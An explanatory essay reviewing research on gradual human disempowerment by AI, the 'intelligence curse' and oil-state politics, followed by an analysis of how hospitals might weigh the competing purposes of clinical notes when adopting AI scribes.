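Jan Kulveit and colleagues made this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). They think economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well partly because these systems needed people to run them, although votes and consumer choice also helped. Replacing people with AI removes that need, even if every AI does exactly what its owner wants. In the paper's scenario, companies and ministries adopt AI because it works better, and those that hesitate fall behind, whereas many other accounts of AI catastrophe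 involve a machine that deceives or overpowers people.

### How each system could drift

Companies serve people because people are their workers and, thanks to their wages, their customers. If AI does the work, less of the spending that determines what companies produce will come from wages, and more from the owners of AI and from other companies. People may also stop making the important decisions. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a summary by a career advice organisation, describes a scenario in which boards overrule their AI and share prices plummet because the AI had a far better strategy. Directors would then learn not to overrule it, even though they would still have the right to.

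Songs, customs and beliefs used to spread only if people passed them on, so a custom that ruined everyone who adopted it tended to die out. AI can produce and spread material without relying on people to pass it on, and a media company may use it to make whatever holds people's attention longest. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to compete with people as companions.

Even dictators need officials and soldiers who will carry out their orders, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out. Officials can work slowly or leak documents, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A dictator whose ministries and army ran on loyal AI would have much less to fear from such resistance.

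People often use one of these systems to correct another. For example, voters make the state regulate companies, and workers spend part of their wages on newspapers and political parties. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the systems will instead push one another in the wrong direction. Companies that earn most of a country's income can lobby for the laws they want. A government competing with foreign rivals has reason to let companies automate faster, and AI-generated media may persuade voters not to object.

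Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and ordinary households spend 80 of them. AI then raises output to 1,000 and households' spending to 160. Households are twice as rich, but their share of spending has fallen from 80 per cent to 16, so they have much less influence over what the economy produces. This is a relative loss. If AI companies' demand for land and energy then triples the prices that households pay, their 160 units will buy only what 53 used to, and the loss becomes absolute. People who are twice as rich might not mind a relative loss, but it leaves them with less power to prevent an absolute one. Jedlička (2026) notes in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues compare people in the most extreme version of disempowerment to cattle on an industrial farm.

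### Oil money and AI money

Drago and Laine (2025) make the narrower argument, in *The Intelligence Curse*, that governments look after ordinary people because they bring in money and can threaten a ruler's hold on power through votes or revolt. Suppose a year of schooling costs a government $10,000 and raises the pupil's earnings by $2,000 a year for 40 years. At a tax rate of 30 per cent, the government gets back $24,000, ignoring interest. If AI reduces the gain in earnings to $500 a year, the government gets back only $6,000 and needs another reason to pay for schooling.

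Some governments sell oil and so already have an income that hardly depends on their citizens' work. Researchers call the harm that natural wealth can do to a country the *resource curse*, and Drago and Laine expect AI income to have a similar effect. They think the effect will be stronger, because oil states still need people to run their armies and ministries, and know that their wells may run dry.

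Oil states differ widely, though. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that credible threats of revolt led Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to build welfare states.

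So rulers who don't need people's work may still treat them well out of fear. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect anyone for long, since a ruler with AI surveillance and armed drones would have less to fear. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI use before governments lose the incentive to do so, overstates the harm that oil wealth does to citizens. It wrongly claims that most citizens of states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

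Countries that get similar shares of their revenue from resources can fare very differently. By Drago and Laine's figures, the share is about 30 per cent in Norway and a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Norway has saved its oil money in a fund worth more than $300,000 per person, while nearly three-quarters of Congolese people live on less than $2.15 a day. Norway had been a stable democracy with a capable civil service for decades before it found oil.

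### What oil has done to governments

*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) reviews the research on politics and concludes that oil and gas help autocracies survive. Between 1960 and 2008, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became a democracy. An analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil had a negative effect on democracy. Other minerals don't show the same consistent pattern, so the Congo is a weaker example than it seems.

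The effect on individual rulers seems to be large. Brausmann and Grieg (2023) estimate that a large oil or gas discovery cuts an autocrat's risk of losing power by 30 to 50 per cent. For an autocrat with a 10 per cent risk each year, that would raise the chance of lasting another ten years from 35 per cent to between 48 and 60 per cent.

Oil did not always have this effect. From 1960 to 1979, countries with and without oil were equally likely to become democratic, but afterwards countries without oil were almost three times as likely to do so as countries with it. Ross attributes the change to the 1970s, when most oil-rich developing countries nationalised their oil industries and rulers got money that had previously gone to foreign companies.

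That suggests that resource money does the most political harm when rulers control it. The leading American AI companies, by contrast, are private and compete with one another. Their income would have the same effect on the government only if the government nationalised them or came to depend on taxes from a few of them. However, companies that rich might gain political power of their own, and research on oil-rich rulers offers little evidence about that.

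*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examined 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 were more democratic. After 15 years, the countries' scores on a 100-point index of electoral democracy had risen by about 9 points relative to the trend among oil producers, and by about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell, while protests for democracy increased and elections became more competitive.

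This is the closest thing to a test of whether governments become more accountable when they need their people more. It can't rule out other events around the same time as the explanation. Compared with countries without oil, the group that peaked after 1980 had mostly just stopped falling further behind.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo raised the best-known challenge to this research in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that countries with and without oil may differ in lasting ways that nobody has measured, so comparing them is misleading. They therefore followed individual countries over long periods and found that changes in oil wealth did not predict changes in democracy. Andersen and Ross replied that this result disappears once the analysis allows for the change around 1980.

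Both sides may be partly right, because a ruler can do more with decades of high income than with a short boom. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* similarly finds that even large swings in revenue have little effect on established oil states. Smith and Waldner (2021) are more sceptical and trace the supposedly global pattern to particular historical events in the Middle East and North Africa. Their explanation is hard to rule out, since most of the oil-rich countries that have never become democratic are in that region.

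Studies of existing democracies, which matter most for Europe and the United States, disagree. Some find that oil makes democracies more stable, some find no effect, and others find that it stabilises rich democracies with strong institutions, such as Norway, but undermines poorer ones. But all seven studies of local politics that Ross reviews found that windfalls keep elected officials in office longer. In Brazil, when federal transfers to a municipality rose by 10 per cent, auditors found 10 to 12 percentage points more corruption.

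### Soldiers, taxes and the vote

Rulers found mass armies easier to raise if they also offered political rights, according to *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026). A ruler could easily break a promise to treat soldiers well after a war, but soldiers who could vote had a way to enforce it. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws date from around the time of major wars. Britain, for instance, gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918. Wars were also expensive, and citizens who paid higher taxes demanded a say in return.

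The timing is suggestive, but wars also topple governments and change people's ideas about what they deserve. Von Knebel reviews other researchers' work, concentrating on reforms that rulers introduced and leaving out revolutions. There are also exceptions. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers, while Hitler and Stalin raised enormous armies without holding free elections. The need for soldiers seems to have strengthened people's bargaining position at times, but what they gained also depended on many other factors.

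Factories created another kind of dependence. Carles Boix, a political scientist at Princeton, argues that industrialisation helped create mass politics by changing where people lived and worked and making them richer. Some scholars add that employers came to support public education because they needed educated workers. Von Knebel objects that schooling took decades to pay off and spread its benefits widely, so an individual factory owner had little selfish reason to support it.

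The evidence about taxes is more direct, though small in scale. Ross describes a field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia, in which a "taxation" treatment led people to monitor public officials more closely and a "windfall" treatment did not. Surveys in 15 African countries found that where resource income had risen, people thought the state enforced taxes less, and they were less likely to demand democracy. A state that stops taxing its citizens may therefore have fewer critics and one less reason to listen to them. People living on a universal income funded by AI companies would be more like the villagers in the windfall group.

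### Whether institutions can outlast the need for people

Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, and neither country took away anyone's vote as a result. Politicians who lose an election have reason to defend democratic rules because they expect to compete in the next one, and judges, parties and newspapers have their own reasons. But both governments still needed their citizens' taxes and labour. AI might end several kinds of dependence on citizens at once, which no modern democracy has experienced.

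Von Knebel also thinks democracies have lasted partly because they outperformed their rivals. One study he cites found that becoming a democracy raised a country's income per person by about 20 per cent. Democracies have also won more of their wars, perhaps because they choose them more carefully, and they have been better at gathering information. If AI gave autocrats good information and a capable workforce without requiring them to allow political freedom, democracies could lose much of this advantage.

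Institutions might also keep their legal authority but lose most of their practical control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes organisations that have the legal right to switch off an AI but no workable alternative to it. Utah's regulators could end up in this position if they let AI prescribe in places that then ran short of doctors. The paper argues that the practical ability to reverse the delegation is what matters. People could make reversal easier by keeping independent backup systems and trained staff, and by rehearsing switching back to them.

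If citizens owned the AI, they would have an income without wages, and politicians might be reluctant to offend so many shareholders. But shares are legal claims, worth something only while the state enforces them. They also don't replace the leverage workers get from being able to strike. A strike by half of all workers could cut a country's output by 30 per cent if workers produce 60 per cent of it, but if they produce only 5 per cent, even a general strike would cut output by just 5 per cent.

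*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes giving people leverage similar to workers' power to withhold their labour. For example, each citizen could hold a digital key to a small part of the country's computing power, which would run only while they agreed to rent it out. Refusing to rent it out would be a substitute for striking, provided that the owners of the data centres could not bypass the keys.

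Rich democracies also pay for the care of many severely disabled and terminally ill people who will never repay them, and most voters think this is right. Expected tax revenue can't explain this, so moral norms must be part of the reason. Drago and Laine could reply that these people have relatives who vote and pay taxes, and that they are a minority whom everyone else can afford to support. The norm would be harder to uphold if nearly everybody needed support. Drago and Laine expect that a country that taxed AI to pay for that support could fall behind competitors that didn't.

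Jedlička mainly objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out people fighting back. The feedback loops they describe only make matters worse, but people in real societies notice what is happening and organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. The workers AI threatens are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single, permanent, worldwide loss of power less likely.

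This is a fair criticism of a scenario in which nobody resists, but Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting direct effect. Kulveit and colleagues assume that an AI-assisted security force could contain a revolt. Resistance is also most effective while people's work is still needed, so the prospect of it is more reassuring about the next few years than about a fully automated economy.

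*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a more optimistic view, that AI will change most jobs without eliminating them and that displaced workers will retrain, as they did in earlier industrial revolutions. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that those changes took decades and AI could move far faster. The employment figures so far fit the optimists' view better, with losses concentrated among young workers in a few occupations. Slow change would help most if people used the time to build new protections. Norway had strong institutions before its oil money arrived, and such institutions might be much harder to build once people have lost their leverage over the state.

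80,000 Hours also suggests that advanced AI might itself help people avoid the problem. An honest AI adviser could warn a government that it was becoming too dependent, but the government might ignore the warning if it expected its rivals to keep automating. 80,000 Hours takes the risk seriously but is very uncertain how likely it is.

### What early evidence would look like

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They think the curse will be taking hold when governments depend on AI companies as heavily as oil states depend on oil. But a government can depend heavily on one industry and still serve its people well, as Norway's does.

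*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds a test of force, which is how many people have to cooperate before a government can coerce the rest. Early signs of change include AI surveillance, which at least 75 of 176 countries were already using in 2019, and the Pentagon's Replicator programme, which set out to field thousands of autonomous systems. These examples show that the tools are spreading, but not that any government needs fewer loyal people than before, since police officers still have to arrest the protesters that cameras recognise.

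Individual dependence on AI is different from the state's dependence on its people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, looks for cases where AI distorts someone's view of reality or leads them to judgements that are not really their own. It treats gradual disempowerment as a more permanent and structural problem. The two problems could be connected if people working with AI were more efficient than people alone but pursued values they would not have chosen. But someone who takes bad advice from a chatbot still votes and pays taxes, so a rise in such cases would not by itself show that the state needed people less.

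The decline of democracy and the fall in American workers' share of income are also not good evidence that any government is already neglecting its citizens because AI has made them less useful. Von Knebel cites data showing that 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023, but this was before AI had replaced many workers, so something else must have caused it. Most of the fall in workers' share of income came before AI too. Economic power is still fairly dispersed. Hadshar (2025) reports in *Extreme power concentration* that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 per cent.

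The political effects of AI revenue may appear first in local government. Loudoun County in Virginia, for example, already gets a large part of its tax revenue from data centres. If this revenue affects politics as oil revenue does, incumbents in such places are likely to start staying in office longer than those in similar counties without data centres, and residents to watch less closely how officials spend the budget.

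## How to decide which purpose should govern

When a county takes in money from data centres, its residents may watch the budget less closely, as a side effect of a decision about something else. Hospitals are now making a similar decision when they buy AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. They buy them mainly to save doctors' time, but scribes may also change how young doctors learn to think.

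When an institution's purposes diverge, people can follow its founders' intentions, restore an earlier balance, agree on a practice without agreeing on its purpose, give each purpose a separate institution, consult those affected, or run a trial. Each method works in some circumstances and fails in others. Clinical notes are a good test case because they serve several purposes and researchers have begun to measure how AI scribes affect the notes.

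### What a doctor's note is for

*Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes* (Chen, Leung and Bajra, 2026) gives the clinical note four aims. It helps the doctor remember what they found and why they acted on it, and it tells colleagues the same things. It gives insurers, lawyers and administrators a record. It can also help patients understand their illness, now that many of them can read their notes.

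Writing a note has another benefit for doctors in training, called residents in the United States, because it makes them pull scattered information together, decide what matters and commit to a diagnosis.

Much of the typing has little to do with that. Chen and colleagues argue that notes became a burden because administrators, regulators and insurers kept adding requirements, not because writing notes is inherently burdensome.

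### What scribes save and what they miss

Scribes seem to make doctors' work feel easier. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 review, describes a trial that randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors to one of two scribes or to neither. Doctors with either scribe reported a significantly lower workload. The evidence that scribes save time is much less certain, since the review's combined estimate is consistent with either a large saving or notes taking longer.

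Doctors may overestimate how much time AI scribes save them. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most doctors reported saving hours each week, but the records system showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. That average covered only the heavier users.

Residents may gain far more from a scribe than the average clinician does. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) cites a study of 8,581 clinicians at five academic health centres. For every eight scheduled hours, those who adopted a scribe saved an average of 13 minutes on electronic records, while residents saved 94 minutes, about a fifth of their day.

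The evidence on burnout is mixed. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* found that the share of participants reporting burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 per cent after 30 days with an AI scribe, but it only compared results before and after. The ambulatory pilot found no significant change.

Raka and colleagues report that AI notes score higher than doctors' own for thoroughness and organisation, but lower for accuracy and internal consistency. The most common mistake is an omission, which a doctor checking the draft may easily miss because nothing on the page looks wrong.

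The effect of AI scribes on residents' reasoning is the least certain. In *Integrating AI Scribes into Medical Education*, Abernethy, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe a pilot at Johns Hopkins in which 48 residents used scribes to produce nearly 1,000 notes over six months. They warn that trainees may become "passive editors" and propose seven safeguards, including that residents show they can write a good note before using a scribe and that they edit every draft. These precautions are sensible, but they are not evidence about how scribes affect reasoning. In October 2026, Raka and colleagues wrote that no study had measured whether residents catch the errors in AI notes, or whether they still develop the reasoning that writing notes used to teach.

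The closest thing to a test is *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (Talwalkar, Wright and colleagues, 2026). At Yale, 104 first-year medical students interviewed and examined an actor playing a patient, then wrote a note. Of these, 47 then read an AI scribe's note of the same consultation and revised their own. Senior students scored both versions without knowing which was which. The scores hardly changed, except that the opening statement of the patient's complaint got slightly worse, probably because the AI usually left out how long the symptoms had lasted. Nine of the 12 weakest writers improved and eight of the 12 strongest declined. Some of that would have happened anyway, since people with an unusually low or high first score tend to score closer to the average the second time.

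Talwalkar and colleagues think the notes may have held up because the students had to make their own judgements before they saw the AI's version. A hospital resident with a scribe normally sees the AI's draft first. This is somewhat worrying because psychologists have found that people learn information better by producing it than by reviewing it. But nobody knows whether residents lose any reasoning, or how much.

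### Following the founders

The most respectful method is to find out what an institution's founders wanted and preserve it in the new conditions. Lessig calls this *translation*, and it worked for wiretaps because the framers of the Fourth Amendment had deliberately chosen to protect privacy.

Lawrence Weed, an American doctor, is the nearest thing to a founder of the modern clinical note. In 1968 he introduced the format that many doctors still use, which sets out what the patient reports, what the doctor observes, the doctor's assessment and the plan. He called his article "Medical records that guide and teach", so a hospital following Weed would care about both guiding treatment and teaching. But if an AI scribe's notes guide treatment better and teach residents less, the title doesn't settle which purpose should govern, because in 1968 nobody could produce the record without someone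 thinking through the case.

Lessig describes a similar difficulty with the Sixth Amendment, which gives a defendant the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him". In 1791 a defendant who could see a witness was also visible to the witness. With television, one can see the other without being seen. In *Maryland v. Craig* (1990), the Supreme Court decided that the Constitution requires only one-way confrontation, at least when there are strong reasons not to require it in both directions. Lessig liked the result but couldn't see what it was based on, since the framers had never had to choose and might well have disagreed.

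This is a latent ambiguity, and the danger is that judges will settle it while claiming only to translate. Translation also doesn't help people who know what the founders wanted but no longer want it themselves. Lessig would rather courts say openly that a choice is necessary and start a debate about it, even if someone else eventually decides.

### Restoring the old balance

Orin Kerr, another American legal scholar, relies less on founders' intentions. In *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011), he observes that the Supreme Court tends to tighten the rules on searches when technology makes evidence much easier for the police to obtain, and to loosen them when technology makes it harder. So the police need a warrant to point a thermal imager at a house, but not to search a car. Kerr compares judges to drivers who keep a constant speed in the mountains by pressing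 the accelerator uphill and easing off downhill. He calls this *equilibrium-adjustment*, and according to Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment*, he believes the court has now adopted it as its method.

The theory is attractive because judges who disagree about why privacy matters can still agree that people suddenly have less of it, but they do need to agree on a starting point. In the thermal imaging case, the police were looking for the hot lamps used to grow marijuana indoors. Slobogin (2011), in *An Original Take on Originalism*, points out that in the eighteenth century heat came from fires, and anyone on the road could see the smoke. A court that wanted to restore the balance of 1791 should therefore have let the police use the imager without a warrant.

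Slobogin adds that practices such as school drug tests and airport checkpoints have no earlier balance to restore, and that people's views about privacy change. Somebody also has to judge when the balance is right. Blackman (2011), in *Scott Greenfield reviews Orin Kerr’s new article*, quotes a critic who complains that the balance is one seen by "a very select group" rather than by society.

A hospital trying to restore the balance among the purposes of clinical notes would have the same trouble choosing a baseline. Going back to the year before it bought its AI scribe would bring back the insurers' requirements along with the clinical reasoning, and if it chose 1968 instead, it would have to imagine a resident's day without computers.

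Kerr's approach is more useful for deciding how to use the 94 minutes. A hospital could fill them with extra patients, so that residents would see more people and think less about each one. Someone who wanted to keep the old balance between work and training would return some of the time to teaching. But nobody has measured how much residents learned from writing the notes, so the hospital would have to guess how much time to return.

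### Agreeing on the practice and leaving the theory alone

A hospital could also follow Sunstein and agree on a rule without arguing about purposes. Suppose the rule is that the scribe drafts the history of the illness and the resident writes the assessment and plan. Teachers might support this because it makes residents think, lawyers because a doctor can explain each decision, and nurses because they find the plan clearer.

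This is an incompletely theorized agreement, and it is quick, easy and polite. It would probably work for a year or two, but it is vulnerable to the same kind of change that caused the problem. Once a scribe writes assessments that nurses find clearer than a resident's, the nurses have no reason to support the rule, while the teachers need it as much as before. The agreement also doesn't protect a purpose that no one in the room mentions, and a supervisor can't tell from a finished assessment whether the resident wrote it.

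### A separate institution for each purpose

If one practice can no longer serve every purpose, people can create a separate practice for each. For journals, Törnberg proposes judging a paper's soundness separately from its significance. In hospitals, the scribe could write the official notes while residents practised separately. Raka and colleagues suggest regular "AI-off" exercises, in which trainees examine a simulated patient and write the whole note themselves.

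Residents can practise writing notes without giving up all the time that scribes save. Suppose a resident writes ten notes a day, each of which takes 12 minutes alone or 3 minutes with a scribe. Using the scribe for all ten saves 90 minutes. If the resident writes three alone for practice, the scribe still saves 63 minutes.

Supervision is the harder cost to cover. If a senior doctor spends ten minutes discussing each practice note, three notes a day from each of 20 residents will take ten hours a day. In the past, supervisors read residents' notes partly because the hospital needed the notes to be right, so the hospital paid for some of the teaching as part of patient care. No patient is waiting for a practice note, so a busy hospital can cancel the exercise without anyone complaining that day. Splitting off a purpose therefore works best when somebody will pay for it separately.

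It also assumes that the purposes are separable, which they may not be. Residents may reason more carefully about a frightened person they will see again tomorrow than about an actor. And a doctor who has struggled over a note probably knows the patient better at the next visit, which helps the patient as well as the doctor's education.

### Asking the people affected

Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour want communities to discuss openly which purposes to preserve, and to include in that discussion the people whose interests others might overlook. They give the mathematicians' declarations as an example. Theirs is the only one of the six methods that treats choosing between purposes as a decision and addresses who is entitled to make it.

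For clinical notes, a hospital would have to consult residents, senior doctors, nurses, patients and the staff who deal with insurers. It would learn things that no founder could have told it, such as whether patients mind a machine listening. It should be more careful with participants' beliefs about the AI's effects. Of the 47 Yale students who worked with the AI note, only ten agreed that it might reduce their ability to learn to write a good one. The majority may be right, but the Middlebury students greatly overestimated how much AI would help them, and a resident who saves 94 minutes a day has a reason to be optimistic. The hospital also can't consult the patients whom these residents will treat in 2045, who may have the most at stake.

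Open discussion can also make things worse for the weaker side. Under a vague policy, a teacher can insist that residents write their own assessments, and nobody has to object. If the hospital holds a meeting and votes that speed comes first, the teacher loses that freedom. Sunstein favored leaving deep questions alone partly to spare people this sort of defeat. The case for deliberation is much stronger once the old arrangement has stopped working, because then somebody will lose with or without a meeting.

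### Trials that can be undone

A hospital that doesn't know how scribes affect reasoning could try to find out before committing. Kerr similarly thinks the Supreme Court should usually wait to regulate a technology until it and its uses have settled down, or else make rules that expire, because a judge who regulates too early is likely to get it wrong.

Waiting suits a court better than a hospital, because a hospital's residents will finish their training before the technology stabilizes. Rules that expire are more promising. A hospital could give half its residents an AI scribe for a year, have all the residents write notes without AI at the end, and let the policy lapse unless someone argues for renewing it.

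The trial would need to be large. With 24 residents in each group, half of the 48 in the Johns Hopkins pilot, researchers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is very large for a change in training. For the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.2, they would need nearly 400 residents in each group, which would require many hospitals to work together. A small trial that finds no effect on reasoning would therefore be weak evidence that there is none.

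Even a large trial could miss poor judgement, which might appear only several years later, when residents practise alone. A hospital can cancel its contract with the scribe company, but it can't give a doctor those years of training again. A trial can also measure how each policy affects speed, accuracy and reasoning, but it can't determine how much of one is worth giving up for another.

The methods are more useful together. Hospitals could agree for now that residents write the assessment themselves, jointly test the rule's effects over two or three years, and then let a group that includes residents and patients decide what to keep. Translation and equilibrium-adjustment would help less here, because Weed did not rank his purposes and the old balance included so much clerical work. They are better suited to constitutional rights, where people have good reason to distrust whoever is in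 power and so want a standard that comes from outside the current argument.

### Which purposes institutions are likely to save

Most institutions will not choose a governing purpose this carefully. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour predict that repairs will favour whatever evaluators need, because evaluators are the first to notice a loss. They also expect institutions to favour purposes that are easy to describe and measure, and purposes with powerful defenders. They expect the product to come before everything else where powerful people care mainly about it.

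AI scribes fit this pattern so far. Hospitals can measure minutes, burnout scores and completed records, and these are mostly what the studies measure. Many doctors interviewed for *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* attributed the spread of scribes to pressure on organisations to raise productivity and cut costs. Residents' reasoning has defenders too, but they are mostly teachers writing in medical journals.

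The prediction has a second part, which Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour call *redescription*. People come to treat an institution's most visible output as its whole purpose, so they no longer see losing its other purposes as a loss. They take an example from the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who wrote in 1984 about central heating replacing the hearth. A family with a hearth had to chop wood, carry it and tend the fire, and they gathered round it in the evening. Once a boiler supplied the heat, all this looked like an inefficient way to get warm. Similarly, when a hospital calls note-writing "documentation", it already makes the task sound like a job for a machine.

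Redescription can also begin with frustration. Journal editors who can't find out whether authors did their own thinking may give up and judge only the paper. After a few years, they may believe that the thinking never mattered.

In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes something similar happening to individuals. A relative of Nguyen's went on holiday to Europe with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily goal. *Value capture* occurs when someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and starts making decisions by that version instead. Nguyen objects that people should keep adjusting their values as they gain experience, and that those who adopt a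 ready-made number stop doing so. Value capture differs from redescription in that it changes what an institution's members want rather than the institution's official purpose. A resident whose hospital displays the number of notes finished by six o'clock may come to consider any day with no unfinished notes a good one, regardless of what happened to the patients.

Neither process shows that the old way was better. Few people with central heating want to go back to chopping wood, and the person who carried the wood in may have enjoyed the fire least.

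### What would refute the prediction

Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour's prediction is plausible, but we could make it fit almost any outcome afterwards. If a university introduces oral exams, we could say that its examiners got the evidence they needed, and if it pays for supervised writing instead, we could say that the writing teachers may have had more power than anyone thought.

To test this prediction fairly, researchers would have to list a practice's purposes and rate how measurable and well defended each one is before the institution responds to AI. They would also have to estimate the cost of restoring each one, since universities may prefer oral exams because they cost less than a term of supervised writing. The prediction would be wrong if institutions restored slow, hard-to-measure benefits about as often as immediate ones that cost the same to restore.

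Some evidence already counts against it. School districts that ban AI for younger pupils are protecting practice, a formative purpose, and they acted before long-term evidence was available. The employers in Galdin and Silbert's simulation had little financial reason to replace uninformative cover letters, even though they were the evaluators.

For clinical notes, the strongest evidence against the prediction would be hospitals that paid for residents to have protected time to write without AI before anyone had proved harm. Raka and colleagues looked at published information from the 25 American medical schools with the most federal research funding. By May 2026, none of the AI courses they found dealt explicitly with scribes. That fits the prediction, but medical schools may also just be slow to change. When hospitals adopted electronic records, medical schools largely kept students away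 from them and did not organise formal training, even though the hospitals doing the evaluating needed doctors who could use them.

### Whether AI erodes institutions by design

Choosing a purpose will not be enough if AI weakens the people who have to choose. Hartzog and Silbey (2026) argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that it does. They use "institution" to mean the shared norms of a field such as medicine, rather than an organisation such as a hospital. They think AI damages these norms even when it works as designed and nobody intends harm. People who hand over skilled tasks lose expertise. Automated decisions remove moments when someone might have stopped to think or object. People who deal with machines also deal less with one another, so they have less reason to trust one another or share a purpose.

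On this view, institutions can survive a change of purpose only if their members still know enough, and argue enough, to manage it. Hartzog and Silbey mention the March of Dimes, an American charity that set out to defeat polio and, after the vaccine succeeded, turned to preventing birth defects and infant deaths. Applied to hospitals, their argument implies that doctors who had never learned to reason through a note would struggle to notice what was missing from their training, and that all six methods would then work less well each year.

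Hartzog and Silbey conclude that AI is "a death sentence for civic institutions", which is much stronger than the evidence supports. The pupils in Sierra Leone shared their AI tutor with a partner, so AI does not have to isolate people. According to Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with courts, universities and newspapers as these ought to be. But someone who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help.

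Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell in April 2026, thinks the real disagreement is about risk. Perlman weighs costs against benefits, while Hartzog and Silbey reason like people who fear an irreversible catastrophe and so want precautions first. Horwitz has a good deal of sympathy with Hartzog and Silbey, but notes that people had been losing respect for institutional roles and rules well before generative AI arrived.

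He also gives an example of an inherited burden that did not deserve protection. Newspaper typesetters once went on strike against computers. The strike failed to keep computers out, and it helped put four newspapers out of business, including the *New York Herald Tribune*. The typesetters lost work they were proud of, but readers wanted the news, and setting type in metal added nothing to it.

Precaution makes most sense where the damage would be hard to reverse. By that standard, a hospital can be fairly relaxed about giving AI scribes to experienced doctors, since it can withdraw the scribes later, but it should be more cautious with residents.

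### When effort is part of the point

Some inherited burdens should go, and recognising them depends on knowing what people are trying to achieve. Suits compares a climber with someone who takes a helicopter to the summit. A rescue team looking for an injured climber should take the helicopter, because they want to be at the top and walking would only waste time. But someone who wants to climb the mountain can't do it by helicopter, because the effort is part of what they want.

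A third person might walk up the mountain every morning to keep fit. The helicopter is useless to them too because they need the effort, but they could get that from a treadmill instead.

One way to find out what purpose a burden serves is to imagine replacing it and see who still objects. In 2023 Vanderbilt University's Peabody College sent students a message of condolence after a shooting at another university, with a note disclosing that ChatGPT had helped to write it. The students were upset. They wanted someone to have thought about the deaths and worked out what to say, so neither a better-written message nor proof that the staff had worked hard on something else that day would have satisfied them.

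The test does not settle every argument, because people can sincerely disagree about the purpose of what they are doing. Some mathematicians want to work out proofs themselves, while others mainly want to know the results. An institution can often accommodate both, provided that those who get a proof from AI don't claim to have worked it out themselves.

For clinical notes, the answer varies with the person and the part of the note. Nobody would miss the boxes that doctors fill in for insurers. An experienced doctor who has already reasoned through a case in front of the patient mainly needs the finished note, and may as well use the AI scribe and check the result, although reasoning skills can fade without practice. A resident needs the practice of writing the note, which supports the rule Abernethy and colleagues propose, that residents should master writing notes before they use a scribe.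 The reason for the rule is that writing notes teaches reasoning, so if simulated patients turned out to teach it just as well, hospitals could let the scribe write all the real notes from a resident's first day.
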